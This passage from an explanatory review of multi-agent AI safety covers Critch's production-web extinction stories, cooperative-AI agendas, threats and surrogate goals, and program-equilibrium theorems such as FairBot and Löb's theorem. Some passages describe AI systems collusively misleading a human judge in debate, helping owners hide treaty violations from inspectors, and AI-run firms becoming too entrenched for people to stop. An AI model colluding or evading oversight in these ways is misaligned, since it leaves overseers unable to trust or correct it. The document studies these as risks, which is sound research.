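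Critch rates social choice highly because he expects companies to sell aligned AI systems widely, making society too fast and complicated for people to monitor. Algorithms would then have to hold other algorithms to account, and someone would have to decide which standards to use. He thinks leaving that question to future AI systems is a terrible idea, because people who haven't studied it themselves would be less able to tell whether the answers were reasonable. He also thinks computer scientists can help governments by showing that a proposed rule is technically feasible, which makes the rule harder for companies to dismiss.

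In a comment under Critch's post, Daniel Filan objected that many demands for regulation are unjust or do little for safety. Established companies, for example, can influence rules to keep out competitors. He also pointed out that European Union regulation aligns companies with a particular segment of humanity rather than with Europeans as a whole. Critch replied that he valued the EU's data protection law for starting a process by which governments decide how far companies' systems may reason about people. That answers the complaint about one law, but "society" still isn't a single principal whose wishes a system could follow.

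### A million operations

Critch uses a calculation to argue for studying agents closely. If some basic operation involving AI happens a million times, and any one of those operations could cause a catastrophe, he says that being just 55 per cent sure that none will requires being about 99.99994 per cent sure, on average, that each operation is safe.

If the operations are independent and each is safe with probability p, they are all safe with probability p^1,000,000. Setting this equal to 0.55 gives p = 0.55^(1/1,000,000), or about 0.9999994, so each operation can have only about a six in ten million chance of going wrong. Ordinary testing can't establish that the risk is this low. If the true risk were one in ten thousand, a thousand trials would all go well about 90 per cent of the time, but a million operations would produce a hundred failures on average.

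The operations probably would not be independent, because many would run on copies of the same system and share its flaws. Suppose a design has a 60 per cent chance of being sound and never failing, and a 40 per cent chance of having a flaw that causes one failure in every thousand operations. The chance that all million operations are safe is then 60 per cent, even though the chance that any single operation is safe is only 99.96 per cent. In the extreme case, where the operations all succeed or all fail together, 55 per cent confidence in one operation is enough for 55 per cent confidence in all of them.

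The requirement can't get much stricter than Critch's figure, though. The chance of at least one failure is at most the sum of the individual chances, so a risk of 4.5 in ten million per operation is low enough however the failures are related. His figure is also exactly right if the confidence in each operation assumes that all the earlier ones were safe.

A bigger limitation for the study of groups is that the calculation assumes a single operation causes the catastrophe. Critch also considers harms that accumulate, such as pollution. If society can tolerate 100 units of damage, a million operations can each do at most 0.0001 units on average. (He writes 0.00001, which is ten times stricter than necessary.) This version doesn't need to assume that the operations are independent, and the total damage can be disastrous even if no single operation goes noticeably wrong.

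### Disasters that no single agent causes

The following year, Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) told several stories of human extinction in which no single person, company or AI system is to blame. "Multipolar" means that there are several powerful actors instead of one. A robust agent-agnostic process tends to reach the same result whichever agents carry out its steps. Critch's everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it doesn't matter much who walks in front. To keep one member away from the restaurant, it may be easier to change the whole group's mind than to persuade that person alone.

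In his main story, competing companies sell software that analyses a business and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can do almost all of their work. Businesses that don't automate fall behind, so the rest automate too. The most automated companies make deals fastest and begin to trade with one another, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. Within a few years, software and robots replace all the workers at most of these companies. Each company's real objective is now encoded in a large, opaque network of parameters that earlier training tuned for productivity.

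At first people benefit. Goods are so cheap that nobody can show a court that the companies are doing harm. The companies switch to digital currencies because banks are too slow, and regulators lose the records they relied on. By the time people are certain that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, the companies are too well defended and too essential to stop. They gradually use up resources that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

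Critch then changes who does what. In one version, the software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate to keep up and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies, so stricter countries have to relax theirs or decline. Every version ends the same way because competition keeps rewarding whoever produces faster. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea, writes in a comment (as tkgilbert) that "agent-agnostic" describes cases where roles, such as producer and consumer, explain the outcome better than particular companies do.

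In a shorter story about deterrence, two countries build AI systems to monitor each other's weapons, and each promises to annihilate the other if it detects an attack. One system malfunctions and everyone dies. It makes little difference whether the systems retaliate automatically or alert officials who have orders to retaliate. More accurate detectors would reduce the risk, and so would a relationship in which the countries did not depend on such threats. Critch similarly recommends two kinds of remedy for the production web. One is to give the agents strong preferences against human extinction, and the other is to reduce competitive pressure and find more cooperative ways for companies to deal with each other. He considers both valuable and arguably necessary.

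The different versions make the role of competition clear, but they are weak evidence that the process is robust, because Critch wrote them all and made competition strong enough to win every time. One reviewer of the post, who asks everyone they mentor in alignment to study it, doubted that so much of the economy would always make the most efficient change. Large companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may object. Another reviewer thought the biggest problems do come from agents and that the post distracts from them.

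The logical claim requires a case where every agent meets the standard set by the problem list and the outcome is still bad. The production web also isn't such a case, because its companies have the wrong objectives. If each company reliably did what its owners wanted, and the owners wanted to stay alive, it isn't obvious when the company would start using up the oxygen they breathe.

In a social dilemma, AI systems can all serve their owners faithfully and still leave every owner worse off. Suppose a hundred companies use AI systems that are perfectly aligned with their owners, and each company can choose to expand. Expansion earns a company's owners 5 points but does 10 points of environmental damage, shared equally among all hundred groups of owners. Each group loses only 0.1 points from its own company's expansion, so it gains 4.9 by expanding whatever the others do. If every company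 expands, each group earns 5 points and loses 10, which leaves it 5 points worse off than if no company had expanded.

### Whether alignment should come first

The owners in this example would all be better off with an agreement not to expand, and aligned AI systems might help them reach one. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Reflective Oracles*, made this argument more generally in comments under Critch's post. He started with the usual case for alignment, which is that AI systems might competently do things nobody wants, and developers can reduce that risk if they can control what their systems are trying to do. He added that aligned systems could help people negotiate and draft agreements, partly in reply to Critch's worry that using aligned AI to make the world safer essentially means taking over the world.

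Christiano also saw two ordinary ways to extend the alignment of one system with one person to many people and many systems. Companies and governments already combine the interests of many people, and they could use the same alignment techniques that an individual would. AI systems that represent individuals could also take part in existing institutions such as markets and democracies. If society became too complicated for people to follow, a system that helped its user understand and influence society would still be a case of one system aligned with one person. Christiano agreed that many important problems would remain. He considered better institutions one of the most important things to work on, but doubted that computer scientists were the best people to design them.

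Critch replied that "turning up the volume" on everyone's individual agency would not automatically make society healthier, and might speed up its destruction. He wanted AI systems to fit into society as well as serve their users, so other people must be able to see that a system is beneficial and fair. Otherwise, he argued, people will fight over what it does and compete harder with one another. He accepted that an extremely well-aligned system might make itself more acceptable to everyone else, since its user would benefit, but he preferred to build systems that way from the start. He also thought the largest share of extinction risk came from problems other than individual systems being misaligned with their users or creators.

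The hundred companies' AI systems could explain the dilemma and draft a treaty that all the owners would prefer to universal expansion. But once the treaty was in force, each company could gain 4.9 points by expanding in secret. If inspectors catch a cheating company with probability d and fine it F points, a company does better by complying only when d × F is greater than 4.9. AI could raise d by improving inspection, but it could also lower d, because a system aligned with a dishonest owner would help hide the expansion. Alignment alone doesn't determine which effect is larger.

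Christiano would presumably answer that courts and governments already enforce agreements and would have AI of their own. Critch doubts that present legal norms are developed enough to keep an economy full of such systems stable. But Critch's own proposal faces the same difficulty. A company has a reason to choose a system that serves only its owners over one that is also fair to outsiders, unless customers or regulators insist on the fairer system. This may be why he so strongly emphasizes preparing for regulation.

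They also disagreed about whether making individual systems more reliable makes the world safer. Critch assumed that companies release a system roughly when its reliability reaches some fixed level, so better research brings the release date forward but doesn't make the system safer at release. Christiano suggested that companies weigh reliability against other qualities, such as speed. Suppose they release a system when its scores for the two add up to 10. Without extra research on reliability, they might release it with 5 for reliability and 5 for speed. With that research, they might release a safer system, with 7 for reliability and 3 for speed. Critch replied that reliability matters so much in real decisions that he could treat it as the only factor. Neither offered data on actual releases, which could have tested both models.

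Sammy Martin, another commenter, argued for doing both kinds of work. Martin suggested that experiments with learning agents in social dilemmas might reveal a damaging form of coordination peculiar to AI, which a new regulation might then prevent. Martin asked why anyone would rely entirely on alignment when the alternative was relatively neglected. Christiano said that he wasn't recommending relying entirely on alignment, and that he wanted to understand why Critch considered the alternative much more important even before accounting for neglect. He suspected that most of Critch's unusual conclusions came from unusual estimates of the size of various risks, and said that his own view would change mainly in response to an argument about their relative size.

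One consistent example, such as the hundred companies, is enough to show that aligning every system with its owner does not ensure a good outcome. Sourbut and colleagues proved in 2024 that losses can be nearly total even under perfect alignment, and Hammond and colleagues repeated the warning about conflict in 2025. But an invented example is not evidence of how often real companies or countries will be in that position, how well they will enforce agreements, or whether another researcher would do more good on alignment or on institutions. The Montreal Protocol and the flash crash are real, but Critch and Krueger chose one to illustrate each view, so the two cases can't be used to estimate a success rate.

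Some of these quantities may be measurable. *System Level Safety Evaluations*, a September 2025 post that links to Critch's stories, proposes using groups of AI systems to stress-test the institutions people depend on. The tests would examine whether institutions can withstand coordinated attacks and whether societies under that pressure still end up with accurate beliefs. They would also provide data on how well current AI systems coordinate, which Critch and Christiano had to guess.

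## The cooperative AI agenda and surveys of the field

Other researchers were already writing lists of multi-agent problems when Critch and Krueger published ARCHES in May 2020. That January, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020), from the Center on Long-Term Risk, had proposed research on how to stop powerful AI systems from fighting, coercing one another or getting stuck in social dilemmas. In December, *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) set out a broader agenda. Its first draft dates from August 2019, less than a year after "Embedded Agency". Seven of the eight researchers who wrote it worked at DeepMind, so the interest in groups of agents extended well beyond the critics of agent foundations.

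Dafoe and colleagues define cooperative AI as AI research that tries to help individuals, whether humans or machines, improve their joint welfare. They call the alignment of a machine with its principal a "vertical" problem, because one party's wishes take priority. They study "horizontal" problems, in which several principals' preferences count, taking those preferences as given and leaving alignment mostly to others. Robust delegation, as Demski and Garrabrant describe it, is entirely vertical, so the two lists of problems complement each other with little overlap, although neither was written with the other in mind.

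### Four capacities for cooperation

Dafoe and colleagues sort most of their problems under four capacities: understanding, communication, commitment and institutions.

Understanding means taking account of what other agents will do and why. In one example, two researchers each choose between topics C and D. The column researcher prefers C whatever the other chooses, but would like them both to work on the same topic. The row researcher cares only about working on the same topic as her colleague.

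| | Column chooses C | Column chooses D |
|---|---|---|
| **Row chooses C** | 1, 1 | −0.1, 0 |
| **Row chooses D** | 0, 0.5 | 1, 0 |

If Row knew what Column wanted, she would choose C and both would get 1. But if she thinks Column is more than about 48 per cent likely to choose D, she will choose D herself, and both will do worse. The research problem is how a machine can learn preferences that people can't fully express or have reasons to misstate.

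Understanding each other better does not always help agents cooperate. Suppose two players know that they will play the prisoner's dilemma exactly ten times. Both should defect in the last round, since there is no future cooperation to protect. They should then defect in the ninth round for the same reason, and so on back to the first. The argument reaches the first round only if each player knows that the other knows the number of rounds, and so on for as many levels as there are rounds. Players who reason less deeply about each other may cooperate for longer.

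Communication helps when the players know the payoffs but not which equilibrium to expect. Suppose two hunters get 1 each if they hunt a stag together. A hunter who hunts hares gets 0, and one who hunts the stag alone loses 1.2. Hunting the stag is worth the risk only if the other hunter is at least 55 per cent likely to hunt it too. A hunter who says "stag" is believable, because anyone who expects to be believed will want to hunt the stag.

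Talk is much less useful in the game of Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. Both will say they intend to drive straight, and both can pretend not to hear. Dafoe and colleagues therefore want research on honest communication between agents with reasons to deceive. One approach is cryptography that lets medical researchers learn from patients' records without seeing the records.

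In the prisoner's dilemma, the players already know everything relevant, but understanding and talk are not enough because they have no way to commit. If the row player could bind herself to cooperate exactly when the column player does, the column player would get 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. If she promised to cooperate unconditionally, the column player would do better to defect and get 3. In an example from Dafoe and colleagues, a driver waiting for a parking space is blocking the cars behind him, and would gladly let them pass if they could promise not to take the space. The researchers propose developing languages in which machines could write such conditional promises, along with algorithms for working out which promises to make.

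Institutions are the rules and conventions that shape a game, including prices, reputations and laws. One open problem is whether a navigation app could find routes that are better for everyone than those drivers choose alone, while still giving each driver a reason to follow its advice. In the self-driving car example from Sourbut and colleagues, an app could toss the coin to assign the routes, but the car sent to the beach road would still do better on the autobahn, so it would go there anyway unless something like a toll changed the payoffs.

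The cooperative AI agenda also covers multiple principals, through voting and other methods of group decision. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, in general, only a dictatorship can satisfy a certain set of reasonable-looking conditions on voting rules. Dafoe and colleagues ask whether those are the right conditions for groups that include machines. They also ask whether people should accept a voting rule designed by machine learning if it gives better results but nobody can explain it.

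### Wars, threats and surrogate goals

Clifton discusses some of the same topics but begins with the worst outcomes. Political scientists have long asked why rational countries would ever fight, when both could avoid the losses of war by agreeing to its likely result. Clifton uses an example from Robert Powell to show why one suggested reason, that the countries may be fighting over something they can't divide, is weaker than it looks.

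Suppose two countries dispute a territory worth 100 to each. The stronger would win a war 60 per cent of the time, and each side would lose 20 by fighting, whoever won. War is worth 40 to the stronger country and 20 to the weaker. Drawing lots with the same odds would be worth 60 to the stronger and 40 to the weaker.

Two obstacles remain. If the stronger country loses the draw, it gets nothing and could still expect 40 from a war, so it must be able to commit beforehand to accepting the result. The countries must also agree on the odds. If private information leads each to believe it has an 80 per cent chance of winning, each expects 60 from fighting, and no division of 100 will satisfy both. A division could satisfy both only if war cost each of them at least 30.

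AI systems might be able to make binding commitments more easily than countries can, because they may be able to modify themselves or inspect each other's code. Clifton warns that this could start a commitment race, in which each side hurries to commit to a threat before the other does. Alice and Bob would face the same danger in the card game if both could commit to a policy. Transparency could make the race better or worse. In Chicken, throwing out the steering wheel helps a driver only if the other driver can see it happen, but seeing it also lets the other driver swerve in time.

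One remedy is for each side to commit to its threat only if the other refuses a particular division of the prize. This works if both have the same division in mind. If they use different theories of fair bargaining, they may both carry out their threats, so Clifton suggests committing to a more flexible procedure, such as a series of alternating offers.

Another proposal, surrogate goals, aims to make threats harmless. Suppose a target loses 5 if it gives in to a threat. If it refuses and the threatener carries out the threat, the target loses 10 and the threatener loses 2. The target hands its decisions to a representative that behaves as if it also cared about something worthless, such as a pile of sand. The threatener would lose only 1.9 by attacking the sand, so a rational threatener will threaten the sand instead. If the representative refuses and the threatener attacks the sand, the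 target loses nothing it values.

The target still loses 5 whenever the representative gives in, so the representative should be no more willing to give in than the target was. The threatener also has to believe that the representative cares about the sand. Clifton raises the further problem that the same reasoning might lead the target to adopt a second surrogate to protect the first, then a third, giving up more each time to keep the newest one attractive to threaten.

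The last part of Clifton's agenda bears on whether solutions to the 2018 problems would help with groups of agents. An agent that reads another's source code still has to work out what the code will do, which is a problem of logical uncertainty. An agent that suspects all its hypotheses about the world are false also has good reason to hesitate before committing to a policy. In both cases, progress on commitment may require progress on the 2018 problems. That progress would not be enough, since two agents with excellent world-models could still commit to incompatible demands. Clifton cites Demski and Garrabrant in a footnote, among examples of foundational research that the agenda does not prioritise.

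### Agents that can be copied and simulated

Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, argue that game theory needs new foundations because software can do things that human players can't. But they start with the objection that careful alignment might make game theory unnecessary, which applies to human players too.

In their counterexample, two AI systems each provide half of a service and choose a quality from 0 to 7. The service is only as good as its worse half, and people care only about the quality of the service. Each system's payoff is that quality plus a bonus of 4 for choosing the lower number, or 2 if they tie. If both choose 7, each gets 9, but a system that drops to 6 gets 10. The other then does best by dropping to 5, and they keep undercutting each other until both reach 0, which is the only equilibrium. If the scale ran from 0 to 7,000, the bonus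 would be tiny compared with the quality at stake, but the systems would still end up at 0.

This case needs only one principal, so it extends the earlier argument that perfectly aligned systems can fail principals who disagree. It does not show that perfect alignment with a single principal would fail, because without the bonus, choosing 7 would be at least as good as any other choice, whatever the other system did. A complete solution to robust delegation would therefore remove the problem, but an approximate solution, however close, might not.

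Much of the agenda concerns ways for such agents to cooperate anyway. In disarmament, players take turns giving up options, and each checks that the other has done so before continuing, as countries might scrap warheads in stages. It is computationally hard to tell whether a good sequence of steps exists. But if the players can rule out randomised strategies, cooperation is always attainable, and programmers might do this by taking turns to commit lines of code.

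Agents can also have reason to cooperate because they are copies of each other. Clifton had already discussed a game by Douglas Hofstadter in which 20 people each choose privately between adding $2 to everyone else's payoff and adding $5 to their own. If everyone is generous, they get $38 each. If everyone is selfish, they get $5 each. Suppose each of the others mirrors your choice with probability c and otherwise chooses independently. Being generous then gains you an average of 38c dollars and costs you $5, so it is worthwhile when c is above about 13 per cent. In the two-player dilemma the threshold was one half. Clifton still wants a rigorous account of what makes two programs similar enough for this reasoning to apply, and "Embedded Agency" also lacks one.

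An agent that other agents can simulate may not know whether it is the original or a simulation. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe an investor who can give $10 to an AI system, which receives $30 and may return some of it. A selfish system would keep everything, so the investor gives nothing. But if the investor simulates the system first, a system that seems to have just received $30 might be the simulation. In that case it should return, say, $15, so that the investor will give the real system the $10.

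How likely should it think this is? Conitzer and Oesterheld compare the question to one about a car whose safety system turns on in an emergency and keeps no memory of it afterward. Half of all drivers are good and cause one emergency, and the other half cause two. Some philosophers say that when the system turns on, it should assign a probability of one half to having a good driver. Others say one third, because 100 drivers produce 150 emergencies and only 50 of them involve good drivers. Roughly speaking, either answer leads to good decisions when combined with the right decision theory, so the designer has to choose the method of assigning probabilities and the decision theory together.

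Conitzer and Oesterheld cite "Embedded Agency" when discussing a limitation of program equilibrium. The theory assumes that the people who choose the programs are rational and does not explain how the programs themselves should reason or learn. They also emphasise equilibrium selection, because most of their methods allow several equilibria. If each player acts according to the equilibrium it prefers, the result may be bad for everyone.

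### The agendas beside the problem list

In 2025, Hammond and colleagues organised the field around the ways interactions between AI systems can go wrong. They added collusion, meaning cooperation between AI systems that people don't want, to miscoordination and conflict. They also named seven risk factors. Agents may have different information, belong to networks in which small changes spread widely, or face selection pressures that favour harmful behaviour. Their responses to one another may become unstable, and they may be unable to make credible commitments or trust each other. The list also includes emergent agency and security weaknesses that arise when many agents interact. Some of these apply more to populations than to pairs of players. For example, selection pressures drive the events in Critch's production web story, and emergent agency arises when a group has goals or abilities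 that none of its members has.

The table compares the main entries in these agendas with the four groups of the problem list. "Present" means Demski and Garrabrant name and discuss the problem in that group. "Partly" means they only name it, or discuss a version without independent agents pursuing their own goals.

| Entry in the later agendas | Decision theory | Embedded world-models | Robust delegation | Subsystem alignment |
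|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding other agents | Partly | Present | Partly | Absent |
| Communication | Partly | Absent | Absent | Partly |
| Commitment | Partly | Absent | Partly | Absent |
| Institutions | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Conflict and threats | Partly | Absent | Absent | Partly |
| Cooperation between copies | Present | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Programs that read each other's code | Partly | Absent | Absent | Absent |
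| Equilibrium selection and miscoordination | Partly | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Collusion | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Emergent agency | Absent | Absent | Absent | Partly |

Someone could dispute several of these judgements. Understanding counts as present under world-models because the grain of truth problem is about forming correct beliefs about other players. Dafoe and colleagues would call this a large part of the task, since they think agents that understand each other's strategies well enough can identify and sustain cooperation. But they also think reaching a cooperative equilibrium is often harder than staying in one, because the players have no experience of it to learn from. On that view, "partly" would be a fairer rating.

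Commitment under decision theory is rated only "partly" covered, though the rating could be higher. The agenda uses Alice's card game to discuss in full why an agent would want to bind itself, and updateless decision theory is a proposed answer. The rating is "partly" because Bob never commits to anything, and a commitment race begins only when he can commit too.

Hammond and colleagues worry about emergent agency, in which many agents may come to form a single agent. Demski and Garrabrant worry that the parts of one agent may become agents themselves. A good theory of when a collection of parts counts as an agent might cover both cases, but the remedies would differ because no single designer chooses all the AI systems in an economy.

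The gaps are clearest for institutions and collusion, which have no counterpart in any group. There is little reason to put them on a list about embeddedness, because dualistic agents would face them too, just as they would face the problem of weighing two people's interests. The existence of a separate agenda shows that someone thought these problems worth studying, but not that Demski and Garrabrant should have included them. The case for including programs that read each other's code is better, because only an agent made of the same stuff as its world has code for others to read.

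The later agendas are also not independent evidence of the subject's importance, because the researchers behind them are connected. Oesterheld wrote the notes behind Clifton's section on surrogate goals three years before co-writing *Foundations of Cooperative AI*. Dafoe and colleagues thank Critch for his input, and Clifton thanks Krueger. Demski is connected to this group through his 2021 work with Oesterheld and Conitzer on a learning method that can lead agents to cooperate with their copies.

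Some of the funding is also linked to the 2020 paper. According to GovAI's web page about the paper, *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, it inspired the work of the Cooperative AI Foundation, which then helped to fund Conitzer and Oesterheld. This is a normal way for a field to grow, but it means that a few people's judgement accounts for more of the growth than one would infer from the number of publications.

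### Counting games and citations

Dafoe and colleagues tried to measure how neglected cooperation is within multi-agent research. They began with a classification of two-player games in which each player has two actions. If only the order of each player's preferences matters, there are 144 such games, and in the overwhelming majority the players have some interest in common. Pure conflict is even rarer with three players, because two of them can usually gain by combining against the third. Yet many of the best-known successes of multi-agent AI came in games of pure conflict, such as chess, Go and two-player poker.

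This is a count of possible games, and the games people actually play could be distributed quite differently. Dafoe and colleagues think pure conflict is relatively rare in real life too. That is plausible, but a count of the 144 games can't establish it.

They also compared which kinds of multi-agent papers each field cited. They used keywords such as "chess", "social dilemma" and "coalitional" to sort the papers into those about common interest, mixed motives and conflicting interest.

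| Citing field | Share of its multi-agent citations that went to work on conflicting interest |
|---|---|
| Machine learning and reinforcement learning | about 10–15% |
| Other multi-agent research | 4% |
| Economics | 2% |

The difference is large, but even in machine learning at least 85 per cent of these citations went elsewhere. The keywords are also a rough guide, as Dafoe and colleagues acknowledge, and a paper about chess may be useful in very different areas. Research on poker, for example, produced a learning method that others later used to improve performance in mixed-motive games.

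These figures don't measure what share of AI safety research concerns several agents or several principals, because they count only citations to multi-agent papers. Estimating that share would require sorting safety papers by topic, and the result would depend on how one defined the topics. For example, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the game of the robot and the toddler, could count as multi-agent work because it has two players, or as ordinary alignment because it has only one principal. MIRI discusses it under robust delegation, and Dafoe and colleagues discuss it under understanding. Counting it as multi-agent work would make the field look less neglected, even though it doesn't address people who disagree.

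Critch and Krueger's count of 17 out of 29 research directions has a similar weakness as a measure of importance, because they chose both the directions and the categories. Clifton's colleagues have moved towards measuring AI systems. A note on the web version of Clifton's agenda refers readers to a June 2024 plan for empirical work.

### Cooperation at other people's expense

A more basic objection to these agendas is that making AI systems better at cooperating could do harm. If the players in the prisoner's dilemma are two shops, and cooperating means keeping prices high, both shops gain by cooperating but their customers pay more. Conitzer and Oesterheld acknowledge the danger, citing research on collusion between pricing algorithms. They add that some AI safety proposals depend on competition between AI systems, as when two systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge.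 Systems that had learned to cooperate too well might agree to mislead the judge.

The same skills can also be used to coerce. Understanding what someone wants makes it easier to find a threat that will work, and an agent that can make credible promises can usually make credible threats. Dafoe and colleagues concede that it may be hard to train cooperation separately from coercion, particularly if competition between groups is one of the best ways to learn to cooperate. Critch gave multi-agent reinforcement learning a low score because of a related worry, that companies would use the results mainly to run larger fleets of machines.

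Dafoe and colleagues hypothesize in reply that large and widely shared improvements in cooperative skill tend to make people better off overall. They argue that cooperation benefits the people who take part, so if everyone gets better at it, the gains should often outweigh the harm to outsiders. Improvements in coercion should largely cancel out, as when two chess players both train harder. They also point to history, in which large cooperative structures such as states seem to have done better than smaller, more parasitic ones.

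The argument about cancelling out works best for threats that only transfer wealth. For destructive weapons, the case relies on deterrence, which is less reassuring if one malfunction can kill everyone, as in Critch's story of the two countries. The historical argument is suggestive, but a state can outcompete its neighbours without making their people better off. The whole hypothesis also depends on the skills being widely shared, so it gives little reassurance to customers whose software negotiates badly against a large company's.

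They also propose favouring skills that help cooperation more than coercion. Cheap talk is one example, because an agent can ignore it if listening does it no good. Similarly, contracts that need every party's consent are safer than devices that let one party bind itself unilaterally, which are ideal for making threats. This approach is a sensible defence against extortion but protects much less against collusion, because two shops that fix their prices have both consented.

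Clifton is more cautious about the research itself, because better theories of commitment might make threats more common and more effective. Some historians also think that naive use of formal models did harm during the Cold War. Clifton notes that the law does not enforce every commitment people might want to make. A blackmailer typically can't arrange to be locked up for failing to carry out a threat. AI systems that could bind themselves through their own code would not need a court's help, and Clifton asks how much worse off society would be if anyone could make any commitment.

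## Theorems about programs that read each other's code

Clifton's worry about agents that bind themselves through their own code has an exact counterpart in game theory. Suppose two people each write a program to play the prisoner's dilemma for them, and each program receives the other's source code before it moves. The programs are in program equilibrium if neither person could gain by replacing only their own. Moshe Tennenholtz named the idea in 2004, although other researchers had described similar games in the 1980s. Theorems about these games are directly relevant to the logical claim, because some of them depend on a result about self-reference that does not involve strategy.

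### Cooperation between exact copies

Tennenholtz's program cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls it CliqueBot. Suppose the column player submits CliqueBot. If the row player submits it too, both programs cooperate and she gets 2. If she submits anything else, CliqueBot defects and she gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by switching, so the two programs are in equilibrium, even though the game lasts only one round and no court enforces cooperation.

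This cooperation is easy to break. Adding a comment to CliqueBot doesn't change how it works, but the original will defect against the new version. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) points out that a version in Python and a version in C++ would also defect against each other. Two people who can talk beforehand could agree on the exact text, but that is harder for people who write their programs in different years for different purposes. A programmer could also give CliqueBot a list of other acceptable programs, but would have to think of every suitable partner in advance.

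### FairBot and Löb's theorem

A more flexible program would respond to what its opponent does, regardless of how the opponent's code is written. The simplest attempt is to run the opponent's program and copy its move. But if the opponent works the same way, each program keeps starting the other and neither ever moves.

Barasz and colleagues instead studied FairBot, a program that looks for a proof in Peano arithmetic that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if such a proof exists and defects otherwise. Peano arithmetic is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, and it can express statements about programs by encoding the programs as numbers. If everything provable in Peano arithmetic is true, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

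When FairBot plays another FairBot, each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent. Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, settles which one occurs. The theorem is that if Peano arithmetic proves □P → P, then it proves P, where □P is the statement that Peano arithmetic has a proof of P.

Peano arithmetic can't prove □P → P for every P, even though proofs are supposed to establish truths. Critch uses the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, to show why. If Peano arithmetic could prove that the hypothesis is true if it is provable, then by Löb's theorem it could prove the hypothesis itself, even if the hypothesis were false.

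FairBot is a special case because it cooperates when it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates with it. Let A be the statement that FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2, and B the statement that FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1. The symbol ∧ means "and".

1. FairBot 2 cooperates if there is a proof of A, so □A → B. FairBot 1 cooperates if there is a proof of B, so □B → A. Peano arithmetic can prove both statements from the code.
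2. If A and B both have proofs, both are therefore true: (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B).
3. A proof of A ∧ B yields a proof of A and a proof of B, so □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B).
4. Steps 2 and 3 together give □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B).
5. Peano arithmetic proves step 4, so by Löb's theorem it also proves A ∧ B.

Each FairBot therefore finds the proof it searches for, and both cooperate. Barasz and colleagues credit the result to Vladimir Slepnev. The proof treats the two FairBots as separate programs, so they can be written in different programming languages and, within limits, even use different systems of axioms.

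Neither author can gain by switching to another program. Peano arithmetic can't prove that a program that defects against FairBot cooperates, so FairBot defects too and the program gets 1. A program that cooperates with FairBot gets at most 2. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) rederives the equilibrium in an appendix.

*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) explains why this argument is valid even though it looks circular. The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence that refers to itself. For two FairBots, it would be "If this sentence has a proof, both programs cooperate." Suppose the sentence has a proof. Peano arithmetic can verify that proof and then use the sentence to prove that both programs cooperate. Their code then makes them cooperate. So if the sentence has a proof, both programs cooperate, which is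 what the sentence states. This reasoning is a proof of the sentence, so both programs cooperate.

### Proof searches that end

Nobody could run FairBot as Barasz and colleagues define it, because no algorithm can determine for every statement whether a proof exists. Critch studied a version that checks only proofs of up to k characters and defects if none of them proves that its opponent cooperates. Löb's theorem doesn't apply directly to this version. In step 3, for example, extracting a proof of A from a proof of A ∧ B adds a few characters, which could make the proof longer than k.

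Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem that accounts for the length of proofs. Let p(k) be a statement about programs with limit k, such as "two FairBots with limit k cooperate." Suppose the axioms prove, for every k, that if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k) is true. If f grows fast enough, the axioms prove p(k) for every k above some threshold. For two FairBots, f(k) is k, which grows more than fast enough.

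Programs that could actually run can therefore cooperate in this way, and they don't need the same limit or the same code. Each program only has to cooperate whenever a sufficiently short proof shows that its opponent will, and to allow longer proofs for opponents with longer code. Critch and colleagues also have a version for programs that act at random. If each program cooperates with probability q once it has proved that the other will cooperate with at least that probability, both cooperate at least 2q − 1 of the time, which is 90 per cent for q = 0.95.

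The search could still take too long for FairBot to be useful. The programs that Critch and colleagues describe go through all possible strings in alphabetical order. With 100 symbols, there are 10^400 strings of 200 characters, and a proof about a real program would be much longer. Critch and colleagues note that the theorem does not depend on the order of the search. If both programmers put the right proof first, their programs would finish in a fraction of a second. But the programmers would have to guess what kind of opponent to expect, which brings back some of CliqueBot's fragility. Critch and colleagues conjecture that existing proof software could make two such programs cooperate on an ordinary computer, and they ask how different the programs could be.

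### Two programs that prove their own defection

Critch and colleagues call the version of FairBot with a limit on proof length DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". Its mirror image, CUPOD, cooperates unless it finds a proof of at most k characters that its opponent will defect. CUPOD never defects against a program that cooperates with it, but with a limit of ten characters it also cooperates with DefectBot, which always defects, because no proof that DefectBot defects is that short.

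Two CUPODs defect against each other if the limit is high enough, although one would expect them to search for a proof of defection, find nothing and cooperate. A proof that they defect would make them defect, so the axioms prove □P → P, where P is the statement that they defect. The bounded version of Löb's theorem then implies that P has a proof within the limit, which both programs find. The theorem doesn't depend on which of the two moves is better for the players.

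Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science students and faculty members at their talks what two DUPOCs would do. Even after five minutes of discussion, about 95 per cent wrongly guessed that both searches would run out and the programs would defect. The poll was informal, but it suggests that programmers could easily misjudge how such programs will behave.

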